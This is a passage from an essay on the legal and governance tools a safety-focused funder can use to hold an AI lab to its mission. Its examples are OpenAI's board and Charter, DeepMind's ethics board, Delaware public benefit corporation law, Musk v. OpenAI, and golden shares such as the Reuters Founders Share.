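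Donors face a particular risk that their nominee will be removed from the board. In a nonprofit without voting members, the directors normally elect their own successors and may be able to remove a colleague. A promise in a grant letter does not necessarily bind them as directors. The funder's right to appoint a director should therefore be written into the certificate of incorporation or the bylaws, with a term that lets only the funder remove its nominee without cause. Another term should stop the board from amending either provision without the funder's consent.

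The funder can limit how much a growing board dilutes its vote by setting a maximum board size or by asking for a proportion of the seats. One seat for every six directors, rounded up, would have given Open Philanthropy a second seat as soon as OpenAI's board reached seven. Most teams would resist a proportional rule, and a maximum of seven or nine directors is probably easier to get.

Both sides should agree in advance which conflicts of interest require a director to sit out a vote and which require resignation. OpenAI's practice looks inconsistent. Hoffman left over potential conflicts with his investments, but Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed while building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly competed with OpenAI. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned. The reader who corrected Loeber about the Open Philanthropy seat added, citing press reports,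 that Altman had forced Hoffman out. If that is right, a vague conflict rule can be used to remove directors.

Zilis was Musk's liaison to OpenAI in 2017 and later became a director, after Musk had left the board. Local News Matters (2026) described her relationship with him as close and complicated. A funder may therefore still have a personal connection to a director after its formal right has ended, and a conflict rule should cover those connections as well as investments.

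### DeepMind's ethics board

Even a well-drafted board seat is unlikely to survive the sale of the whole company. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, sat on its board as an "investor director", according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*. He has written that his fund joined the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, a small stake for that much access. But when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, Google became the only shareholder, and the earlier investors no longer had shares to justify a board seat.

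DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, were in a better position to protect its mission because the company had plenty of cash and could have turned Google down. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating, and Google promised to set up an ethics board as part of the deal.

The details stayed secret for years. In 2019 Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that senior London barristers had drawn up a contract, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed. It put DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task, under the ethics board's control. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of the technology. Another source said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board.

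DeepMind's ethics board looks much stronger than a board seat, because it took control of a whole category of technology away from Google. But its authority would begin only when AGI arrived, which in 2017 Suleyman put 10 to 30 years away, as Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* noted. Until then, the board apparently had no power over DeepMind's ordinary products. Google and DeepMind could also disagree about whether a system counted as AGI, and Google would have a strong incentive to say it didn't. Since neither company named the members, outsiders could not tell whether the board was meeting.

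The founders' membership suggests that the agreement was designed mainly to protect DeepMind from Google. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from protecting the public from both companies. A safety funder would want such a board to include people who worked for neither.

### The talks that ended in 2021

The founders also spent years asking for more legal independence. One proposal was to give DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021 without agreeing, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money it had invested.

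DeepMind's accounts help explain its weak position. It lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, and Google covered the losses. Hodson reports that in 2017 DeepMind billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million but spent £200 million on staff alone. A team this dependent on its owner's money has little chance of winning new legal rights from it. The founders had far more bargaining power in 2013, when they could still refuse to sell.

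After the talks ended, oversight of DeepMind's work went to a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives. The report did not mention what happened to the original ethics board. DeepMind said it still had operational autonomy.

Some of that autonomy rested on Hassabis personally. Many employees felt more loyal to him than to Google, so Google risked losing them if it overruled him. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the day-to-day running of DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Nolan (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026) that they feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

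A dispute over military work had already shown how little staff could do without a formal right. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its AI, and that several employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one former employee describes sending a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they did nothing with it before Google signed. The former employee also says that the contract did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An ethics board with authority only over future AGI would have had no say in the deal either.

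### Powers for an oversight panel

DeepMind also ran a more open experiment in 2016, when Suleyman set up an independent panel of nine experts to review its health work, which used sensitive patient records from British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, a board member from outside management. People familiar with the exchange said Suleyman scoffed at the request, though DeepMind said it did not recall this. Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he suspected the panel was just for show.

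The panel's head, Julian Huppert, disagreed, arguing that its governance was more radical than Bracken had expected because members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. This is an advantage over a board seat, given how little Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy has been able to say about his time at OpenAI.

But public criticism works only if the company cares about it and hears it in time. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health division would become part of Google, after giving its partner hospitals three days' notice. Two years earlier Suleyman had written that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. DeepMind said the hospitals would have to consent before any contract moved, and that Google could not use the data for other products. The panel could object, but it could not block the move because it lacked a director's powers.

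A funder could ask for a panel that keeps Huppert's freedom to speak and has some of the power Bracken wanted. The agreement might require the company to notify the panel before releasing a frontier model, signing a military contract or transferring a sensitive division. The panel might then be able to delay the decision for 60 days while it publishes its objections. The agreement should also give the panel its own budget for technical advice and stop the company from dismissing members who object. Executives are more likely to accept a delay than a permanent veto, and 60 days would give directors, regulators and the company's staff time to respond.

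## Writing the mission into legal documents and choosing who can enforce it

A director or panel member who objects to a plan has a stronger case if the company has promised in writing not to carry it out. How much the promise is worth depends on which document it appears in. A company can drop some promises by editing a web page, but others bind it until stockholders vote or the funder agrees. The documents also differ in who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. These are the usual rules in Delaware and California:

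| Where the mission is written | Who can change it | Who can sue if the team ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The team | Almost nobody |
| Grant agreement | The team and the funder together | The funder |
| Nonprofit's purpose clause | The nonprofit's directors | A state attorney general, a director, and sometimes a donor |
| PBC's certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of the stockholders' votes | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

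OpenAI has put its mission in a public statement, a purpose clause and a public benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation. A central dispute in Musk's lawsuit was whether it had also accepted binding conditions on a gift.

### The OpenAI Charter

Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a public statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it typically expected to act when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

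If OpenAI kept this promise, it would do more for a safety funder than any single board seat. But the wording leaves every important judgment to OpenAI, which decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close to AGI. OpenAI can also avoid the promise by concluding that it is still ahead. Nobody outside the company can invoke the promise, and if two labs each believed they were the safer one, neither would ever help the other.

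The promise still helped OpenAI's reputation. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The promise's current status is unclear. In June 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, set out five new principles without mentioning the Charter or the promise. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and found nothing in the new one about stepping aside. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That might lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping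 a rival finish first. In June OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as the ones that guide its work.

Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change. But OpenAI has apparently neither withdrawn nor repeated its 2018 promise, so it is unclear whether that promise still applies, and a funder should not rely on it.

No one is likely to have standing to enforce the promise either. In its Charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. Courts normally enforce a fiduciary duty for the person to whom it is owed, but a member of the public cannot sue OpenAI on humanity's behalf. An investor who bought shares because of a false public statement might recover the money lost, but that would not make the company keep its promise. The main penalty for breaking a public promise is embarrassment, which matters more to a lab that is competing for idealistic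 staff.

### Grant agreements and purpose clauses

A grant agreement is a contract, so the team cannot change it without the funder's consent. Attaching a condition to a gift can also give the donor the right to sue, as a 2005 California appeals court decision shows. The L.B. Research and Education Foundation paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, a public university. The holder had to support basic scientific research, and if UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to another medical school. UCLA took the money but, according to the foundation, failed to appoint a qualified person. UCLA argued that only the state attorney general could sue, but the court disagreed and allowed the foundation's case to proceed.

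The wording of a gift strongly affects whether the donor can enforce its purpose. American judges often follow the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law written by legal scholars. Under its rules, a gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a charitable trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. The recipient must then use the property for that purpose. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was general support, so unless the agreement contained other conditions, Open Philanthropy probably had little basis for suing over how OpenAI used the money.

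A nonprofit's purpose clause covers everything it does, including work that other donors pay for. OpenAI's founding documents stated that its purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". They also stated that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", and that it was not organised for private gain. The ban on private gain is firmer than the other terms, most of which are too broad to stop a particular decision. Almost any AI lab does research and development, and a lab can "seek to" publish its technology for years without doing so.

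In a nonprofit without voting members, the directors can usually amend the purpose clause themselves, although an attorney general may object. The mission statement on a nonprofit's tax return is separate from this clause and even easier to change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company eventually dropped the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

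California once let only its attorney general enforce a charity's purpose. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court extended that right to people with a special interest in the charity, such as its trustees. A board seat is therefore useful for more than voting. As a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, Karnofsky could probably have sued over a serious breach of its purpose even if Open Philanthropy could not.

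### Delaware's rules for a public benefit corporation

The balancing duty comes from section 362 of the Delaware Code, which does not specify how much weight to give profit, the stated public benefit or the interests of the people affected. Suppose a board can release a model now and earn $2 billion this quarter, or test it for three more months. Directors who have considered all three interests can lawfully choose either. The duty therefore protects a cautious board from stockholders who want faster profits, but it does not require caution.

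Section 365 sets a weak test for directors' decisions. A board that read the safety team's report and discussed it before releasing the model would almost certainly pass. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director who stands to make millions from the release can still vote for it.

Delaware lets a company protect its directors from paying damages, except for disloyalty, bad faith and a few other faults. Under section 365, a director's failure to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A funder could ask for a certificate that does count it, at least for decisions about catastrophic risk. The company would resist, with some reason, because careful people might refuse to join a board that exposed them to such claims.

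The ownership threshold for suing, in section 367, applies on the day the case begins. It is 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If every share has the same price, the thresholds are:

| Value of the whole company | Holding needed if private | Holding needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
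| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million |

Listing reduces the holding stockholders need to sue only once the company is worth more than $100 million, when 2% of its value exceeds $2 million. At $500 billion, listing cuts the required holding by a factor of 5,000, from $10 billion to $2 million. Stockholders of a private frontier company therefore find it hardest to sue when the company is most valuable. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, reported in the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), 2% would be about $17 billion.

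Very few stockholders own the 2% needed to sue. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% and Microsoft 27%, according to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026). The Foundation could sue alone, but nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be suing over their own decisions. An early safety investor can lose the right to sue through dilution alone. If it starts with 5% and the shares issued in each new round make up a fifth of the new total, it falls below 2% in the fifth round. It would then need other stockholders to join it.

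Ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to a legal casebook on H2O, an open textbook platform. So fewer of a PBC's stockholders can enforce its duty, even though that duty is broader than an ordinary company's. In these suits, the stockholder must also have owned shares when the disputed decision was made. A safety group that wants to be able to sue a listed AI company should therefore buy its $2 million of shares before the company makes a decision the group might challenge.

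Section 366 of the PBC law also requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on its goals for the public benefit, how it measures progress, and the results. The company need not publish the report, but its certificate or bylaws can require publication, annual reports or the use of an outside standard. These terms would be a small burden on a company and would give an early funder the facts it needs to persuade larger stockholders.

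Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for a PBC to drop its stated public benefit, and this rule was still in the Delaware Code of 2017. The state has since removed it, so a simple majority is normally enough, but a company can write a two-thirds requirement into its own certificate. An early funder should ask for this requirement and make sure that removing it also takes two-thirds of the votes.

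### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most prominent test so far of whether a donor can hold an AI lab to its mission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Musk gave $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's rent. He kept paying the rent until September 2020, two and a half years after he left the board.

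Musk had no written contract. At a hearing in early 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars without one. His lawyer replied that Musk and Altman had been very close and their relationship was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

Musk's evidence came mostly from emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to keep it a nonprofit. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", which expressed his feelings but did not bind OpenAI to anything. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie".

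Musk sued in August 2024 and originally brought 26 claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The court divided them into two phases. He dropped his fraud claims just before the first trial, which left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. First, he claimed that he had made his gifts on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source, that the gifts had created a charitable trust, and that the defendants had broken it. Second, he claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit they should in fairness give up. He also accused Microsoft of helping them break the trust.

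Musk asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, but called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That October OpenAI (2025) asked her to reject the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that no trust existed.

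In January 2026 the judge held that a donor who creates a charitable trust has standing to enforce it, and that Musk had enough evidence of conditions on his gifts for the question to go to trial. OpenAI had argued that money given in line with its existing mission was a general gift. She replied that a gift can carry a condition that matches what the recipient already does, as when a donor gives a research hospital money for medical research. This ruling was the most encouraging part of the case for other donors, although other courts need not follow a trial judge's decision.

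After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to disagree, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and, under the January order, two years to sue for unjust enrichment. Each period began when he discovered the alleged wrong or reasonably should have discovered it. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was in time only if that point came after early August 2021.

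| Event | Years before the lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Altman sends Musk the draft terms of the for-profit arm, August 2018 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI announces the for-profit arm, March 2019 | 5.4 |
| Musk says publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI, September 2020 | 3.9 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion, January 2023 | 1.5 |

Musk argued that he learned the full extent of the change only from the 2023 investment. Some evidence supported him. In 2019 Altman assured him that investors in the for-profit arm understood that they "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence of Altman telling him that the cap on their profits exceeded $250 billion or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The jury evidently thought he had known enough anyway.

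The verdict form, published by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so the court did not decide the merits. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding was "a substantive one". It does reject Musk's account of when he learned the facts, but the jurors never considered whether those facts amounted to a breach. Murray and Andhov, who both teach law, conclude that the main question is still open. The case therefore does not prove that OpenAI kept its promises, or that donors cannot enforce promises made to them.

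Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling. His chances look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one. The rest of the case may also delay an appeal, since federal appeals courts normally wait until the trial judge has dealt with every claim. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him both belong to the second phase. He was still answering the counterclaims in August, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). A smaller donor who sued would probably face counterclaims too.

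### Conditions in writing, deadlines in the diary

Musk would have avoided much of this argument with a one-page document, signed in 2017, stating that he gave the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that he could sue if it did not.

Microsoft might also have learned of a written condition. In its investment agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023, OpenAI assured Microsoft that the deals would not break any obligation to a third party. If OpenAI had signed a condition with Musk, its lawyers would have had to disclose it, get his consent or risk giving a false assurance. Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, but he had no document to check. Large investors usually ask for such assurances, so a donor's written condition is likely to come up in every later funding round.

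Funders should also keep the team's requests for money. Shortly before the verdict, Musk and OpenAI disputed whether OpenAI had "solicited" his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Musk relied on a statute that he said lets solicited donors act when a charity misuses their gifts. An email that asks for money and says what it is for could settle whether a donation was solicited.

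Donating through an intermediary may weaken a donor's right to sue. Musk gave partly through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. OpenAI argued that he had therefore given up any right to sue. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument, but another judge might accept it. The safest course is for the fund to attach the conditions to its grant and for the recipient to agree in writing that the original donor may enforce them.

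Deadlines for suing are harder to manage, because a lab can change gradually. In 2019 a lawsuit would have looked premature, since OpenAI still had a nonprofit in charge and a cap on profits. By 2023 the change was much clearer, but the deadline had passed. Real concealment delays the start of the limitation period, so Musk overstated the problem when he complained after the verdict that the judge had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep quiet for a few years, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The greater danger is a series of public steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit at the time.

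A grant agreement can reduce this danger by naming events that count as a breach, such as moving most of the staff or intellectual property out of the nonprofit, or raising a cap on investors' profits. It can also require the team to confirm in writing each year that none of these events has happened. If the team reports one or doesn't reply, the funder should see a lawyer that month. If the funder would rather negotiate than sue, it can ask for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit for suing while the two sides talk.

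### State attorneys general

Even a careful donor usually has a weaker claim than the state attorney general, who represents the public that a charity exists to serve. An attorney general can rely on the charity's purpose clause alone, without showing that a gift came with conditions. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit. An attorney general can often control that decision, or at least demand changes before the deal closes.

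Attorneys general may also have more time to sue. California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable assets. A state lawsuit filed in 2024 over OpenAI's 2019 transfers to its for-profit arm would therefore have been in time, although Musk's lawsuit that year was too late.

More than one state may have authority over a charity. OpenAI incorporated in Delaware but is based in California, and Gonzalez Rogers rejected its argument that California's law on charitable assets did not apply to it. Founders choose who will police the charity when they choose where to incorporate and keep the assets, so a funder should take an interest in both decisions.

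Critics say attorneys general lack the staff or the will to enforce a charity's mission. In 1964, the court in *Holt* let trustees sue partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. Attorneys general have many responsibilities besides charities, and few state lawyers can judge whether an AI lab's safety work is adequate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected, and may hesitate to take on a large employer over a technical dispute that few voters follow.

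OpenAI's history partly supports the critics. No attorney general publicly challenged the 2019 transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property and employees to the for-profit arm. But by 2025 OpenAI was famous and wanted to restructure, and the two attorneys general obtained conditions after negotiating with it for nearly a year. Attorneys general seem most likely to act when a well-known charity needs their cooperation for a large transaction, and least likely to notice a slow change at an obscure one. A frontier team may be fairly obscure when a safety funder has the most influence over it.

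A funder can make it easier for attorneys general to act. It can negotiate a purpose clause with a few specific prohibitions, because it is much easier for a busy state lawyer to prove that a nonprofit sold control of its lab than to prove that it stopped benefiting humanity. It can keep a dated record of what the team promised and did, and send it to the charity section of the attorney general's office before a deal closes. In California, the attorney general can also authorise a private person to bring the case, which lets a funder supply the money and lawyers the state lacks. The attorney general can still refuse, so the funder also needs rights it can use without anyone's permission.

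## Reserving golden shares and controlling votes

A golden share has little or no economic value, but it carries a veto or the power to appoint directors, which the holder can use without a court's help. The British government kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s so that it could block unwelcome takeovers.

A funder can also ask for ordinary shares with extra votes. Suppose it owns 30% of a company, and each of its shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one. For every 100 shares in the company, the funder has 300 of the 370 votes, or 81%. Stock market investors are used to unequal votes, although founders usually hold the shares with more votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,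 Elon Musk*.

### What the terms have to cover

A company creates a golden share by adding to its certificate of incorporation a class of stock with a single share and a list of matters that need the holder's consent. The Founders Share in Thomson Reuters, the Canadian group that owns the Reuters news agency, is an unusually well-documented example. The group needs the holder's written consent to sell Reuters to an outsider, make certain changes to its share capital, or amend the terms of the Founders Share (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

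A safety funder's veto might cover selling the company or its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), dropping the company's public benefit purpose, reincorporating in another state, and moving most of its staff to another entity. Lawyers would have to deal with the veto before completing any of these steps. A veto over releases is harder to draft, because it needs a test that both sides can check. A general veto over "unsafe" releases would cause constant disputes. Instead, the company might need consent to release a frontier model before an outside evaluator has finished testing it.

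As with a board seat, the funder can keep the share or give it to an independent body. Reuters' owners set up a separate company to hold the Founders Share. That company now has 15 directors, known as trustees, who can serve at most nine years. The committee that nominates them includes representatives of British and Australian press associations and two people, historically judges, who join after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights. Thomson Reuters has one representative on the committee.

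If the holder can sell the share, the share may end up with the buyer the veto was meant to stop. The certificate should therefore void any transfer except to a successor body it describes, and state who receives the share if the holder dissolves.

Guardians need money and information too. The *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021), a contract between Thomson Reuters, the trustees' company and the press associations, requires Thomson Reuters to pay the trustees' costs of enforcing their principles, including legal costs, and to warn them of anything that might breach those principles. The trustees have only about £50,000 in the bank, so in a serious dispute they might depend on their opponent to pay their lawyers. A guardian of an AI team would be safer with several million dollars from the start.

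The veto must also cover changes to itself, including indirect ones. A merger can cancel a class of shares even if nobody amends the certificate, so the consent requirement should apply to mergers and conversions, and any new parent company should have to issue an equivalent share. Reuters' Founders Share has been through several such restructurings. When a new parent took over in 1998, it copied the arrangements into its own constitution. In 2008, two parent companies each issued a Founders Share. When the companies combined a year later, one cancelled its share only after satisfying the trustees that the trustees would keep substantially the same rights.

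### Vetoes and appointment rights

A veto can only block something the company wants to do. A funder that can block a sale may keep the company independent, but it cannot make the company spend more on safety, replace a reckless chief executive or stop a training run that its veto does not cover. Holding a veto takes little work, though, because the guardian may need to judge only a few proposals a year and does not have to run anything.

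The right to appoint most of the directors lets a guardian initiate changes, because new directors can replace the chief executive, raise the safety budget or adopt stricter rules for releases. Anthropic's trust has this power through a single share, and the OpenAI Foundation has both appointment rights and vetoes. But the guardian has to find capable directors and know enough about the company to tell when to replace them.

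The value of a veto depends on what happens when the guardian refuses consent. If it refuses a sale, the company carries on as before. If it refuses a new share issue, the company may be unable to pay its staff, and the guardian will face the kind of threat Weiss described, in which giving in is better than letting the company fail. A safety funder should probably leave ordinary fundraising off the list and block only new shares whose rights would override its own.

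### Four financing rounds

Suppose a funder helps found a lab and buys 4 million of its 10 million ordinary shares at $10 each. The funder also receives one golden share that lets it veto any sale of the company. The lab then raises money four times by selling new ordinary shares, and the funder buys none of them.

| Stage | Price per share | Ordinary shares in total | Funder's ordinary votes | Value of funder's ordinary shares |
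|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | $10 | 10 million | 40% | $40 million |
| Round 1 | $20 | 12.5 million | 32% | $80 million |
| Round 2 | $60 | 15 million | 27% | $240 million |
| Round 3 | $200 | 20 million | 20% | $800 million |
| Round 4 | $1,000 | 30 million | 13% | $4 billion |

Suppose the certificate also requires two-thirds of the ordinary votes for a sale. At first the funder can block a sale with its ordinary shares alone, because it holds 40% of the votes, which is more than a third. It loses that ability in the first round, when its stake falls to 32%, even though the stake has doubled in value. After the fourth round, the other stockholders hold 87% of the ordinary votes, enough to approve a sale without the funder's.

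The golden share still blocks the sale because the certificate requires the consent of a class whose only share belongs to the funder. Without it, the funder would have had to keep its 40% stake by buying 40% of each round. That would have cost $20 million, $60 million, $400 million and $4 billion, in total about 112 times its original investment.

How long the veto lasts depends on its terms. If it ended once the funder's ordinary stake fell below 15%, the funder would lose it in the fourth round. It would also end when the company listed on the stock market if the golden share then converted into an ordinary one, as venture capitalists' special shares usually do.

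### Reuters since 1984

By 1984, British, Australian and New Zealand newspaper groups owned Reuters. They wanted to list it on the stock market while keeping its 1941 principles of independence and freedom from bias, so they created the Founders Share before the listing.

Thomson and Reuters' *Recommended Transaction* (2007) describes how the protection worked. Nobody was allowed to hold 15% or more of Reuters. If anyone did, the directors had to order that shareholder to sell the excess, and the shareholder could not vote in the meantime. If anyone had or sought control of 30% of the votes, the Founders Share carried enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution.

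*Principles and power*, a 2014 interview on The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, reports that the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch went over the 15% limit at about the time of the listing. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold. The trustees' chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, who gave this account, had heard it from his predecessor. If it is accurate, the Founders Share made a powerful shareholder reduce his stake, but it did not change any decision by Reuters' managers.

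The Thomson Corporation tested the limit much harder in 2007, when it offered about £8.7 billion for Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own about 53% of the combined group. The first of the trustees' principles was that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". The trustees could have stopped the deal, as Press Gazette noted at the time, but they supported it.

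The trustees exempted Woodbridge from both limits for as long as the family controlled it. They also accepted a weaker Founders Share while Woodbridge kept at least 35% of the votes. They could no longer outvote the family, but if an outsider tried to take control, they would have enough votes to cancel out the outsider's or to form a majority with Woodbridge.

In return, Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles, which would now cover the whole group. It also had to tell the trustees how it planned to vote on each shareholder resolution. If the trustees thought a vote would breach the principles and the two sides could not agree, the dispute would go to binding arbitration and the meeting would be postponed. The company would also consult the trustees' chairman before appointing or removing the editor-in-chief.

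The combined group enforced the 15% limit on everyone else by diluting the votes of anyone who reached it. If a shareholder of its Canadian parent reached the limit, every other shareholder's votes would be multiplied by one million. Someone with 20% of the shares would then have about one vote in four million.

Ellemann-Jensen defended the deal by citing another of the principles, which requires Reuters to keep its leading position in the news business. He said Reuters no longer had the resources to do so and would have continued "down the drain" if the trustees had refused. A journalist in China had asked him how staff could be sure the trustees would not break their principles again, and he told The Baron it was a very good question.

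The trustees' choice was defensible because they could block a buyer but had no money to offer Reuters instead. A safety guardian could easily find itself in the same position if a struggling lab's best offer came from a less careful company. The trustees at least bargained while Thomson needed their consent, and they got a right to arbitration that few minority guardians have.

Thomson Reuters needed the trustees' consent again in 2018, when it agreed to sell 55% of its financial data business to investors led by the private equity firm Blackstone. The trustees agreed to narrow two of the five principles to cover only Reuters instead of the whole group. As part of the deal, the data business promised to pay Reuters at least $325 million a year for news for 30 years. According to The Baron's *Safeguarding Reuters*, Reuters' future was the biggest sticking point in the negotiations.

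The payment was only slightly more than the data business had already been contributing, but a 30-year contract is much harder to cut than an internal budget. The contract mattered because Reuters' sales to other media had lost money for more than a decade. Thomson Reuters now needs the trustees' consent to change the contract in any way that would reduce the annual fee. It is unclear whether the trustees demanded the original payment, so the deal is at best suggestive evidence of steering.

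The trustees seem to have had little influence over daily editorial decisions. Ellemann-Jensen said they were neither an ombudsman nor a court. They had often discussed whether Breakingviews, Reuters' opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias, but had reached no conclusion.

The Founders Share is more than 40 years old and clearly gives its trustees a written right to stop a sale of Reuters. The trustees still hold the share, but a single family controls the parent company through Woodbridge, whose stake has grown to about 70%, according to a Thomson Reuters ownership filing.

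### Controlling votes at Novo Nordisk and Hershey

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a minority of the capital of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, but has 77% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board*. In 2025 the foundation used those votes to replace much of the company's board.

The board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced in October that the two sides could not agree and that, given the foundation's majority, the board would call a shareholder meeting to elect new directors. Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at the meeting on 14 November, Novo Nordisk reported that day. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of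 the company, became chair of the company's board.

The foundation opposed the board's plan and got its way, which is clear evidence of steering. The directors gave in before anyone voted because they knew what the result would be. A veto over new appointments could have blocked the board's candidates, but it would not have let the foundation appoint its own.

The foundation also had to provide someone to do the work. Sørensen planned to stay for two or three years and told investors that he did not want this kind of intervention to become normal, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*. A safety funder with an appointment right should keep a list of people who could join the board at short notice.

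Hershey, the US chocolate maker, has a similar structure, but its best-known dispute shows a different problem. A charitable trust that funds a school for poor children controls the company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the trust at that time owned about 30% of the shares and had over 75% of the votes. The trust now has about 80% of the votes.

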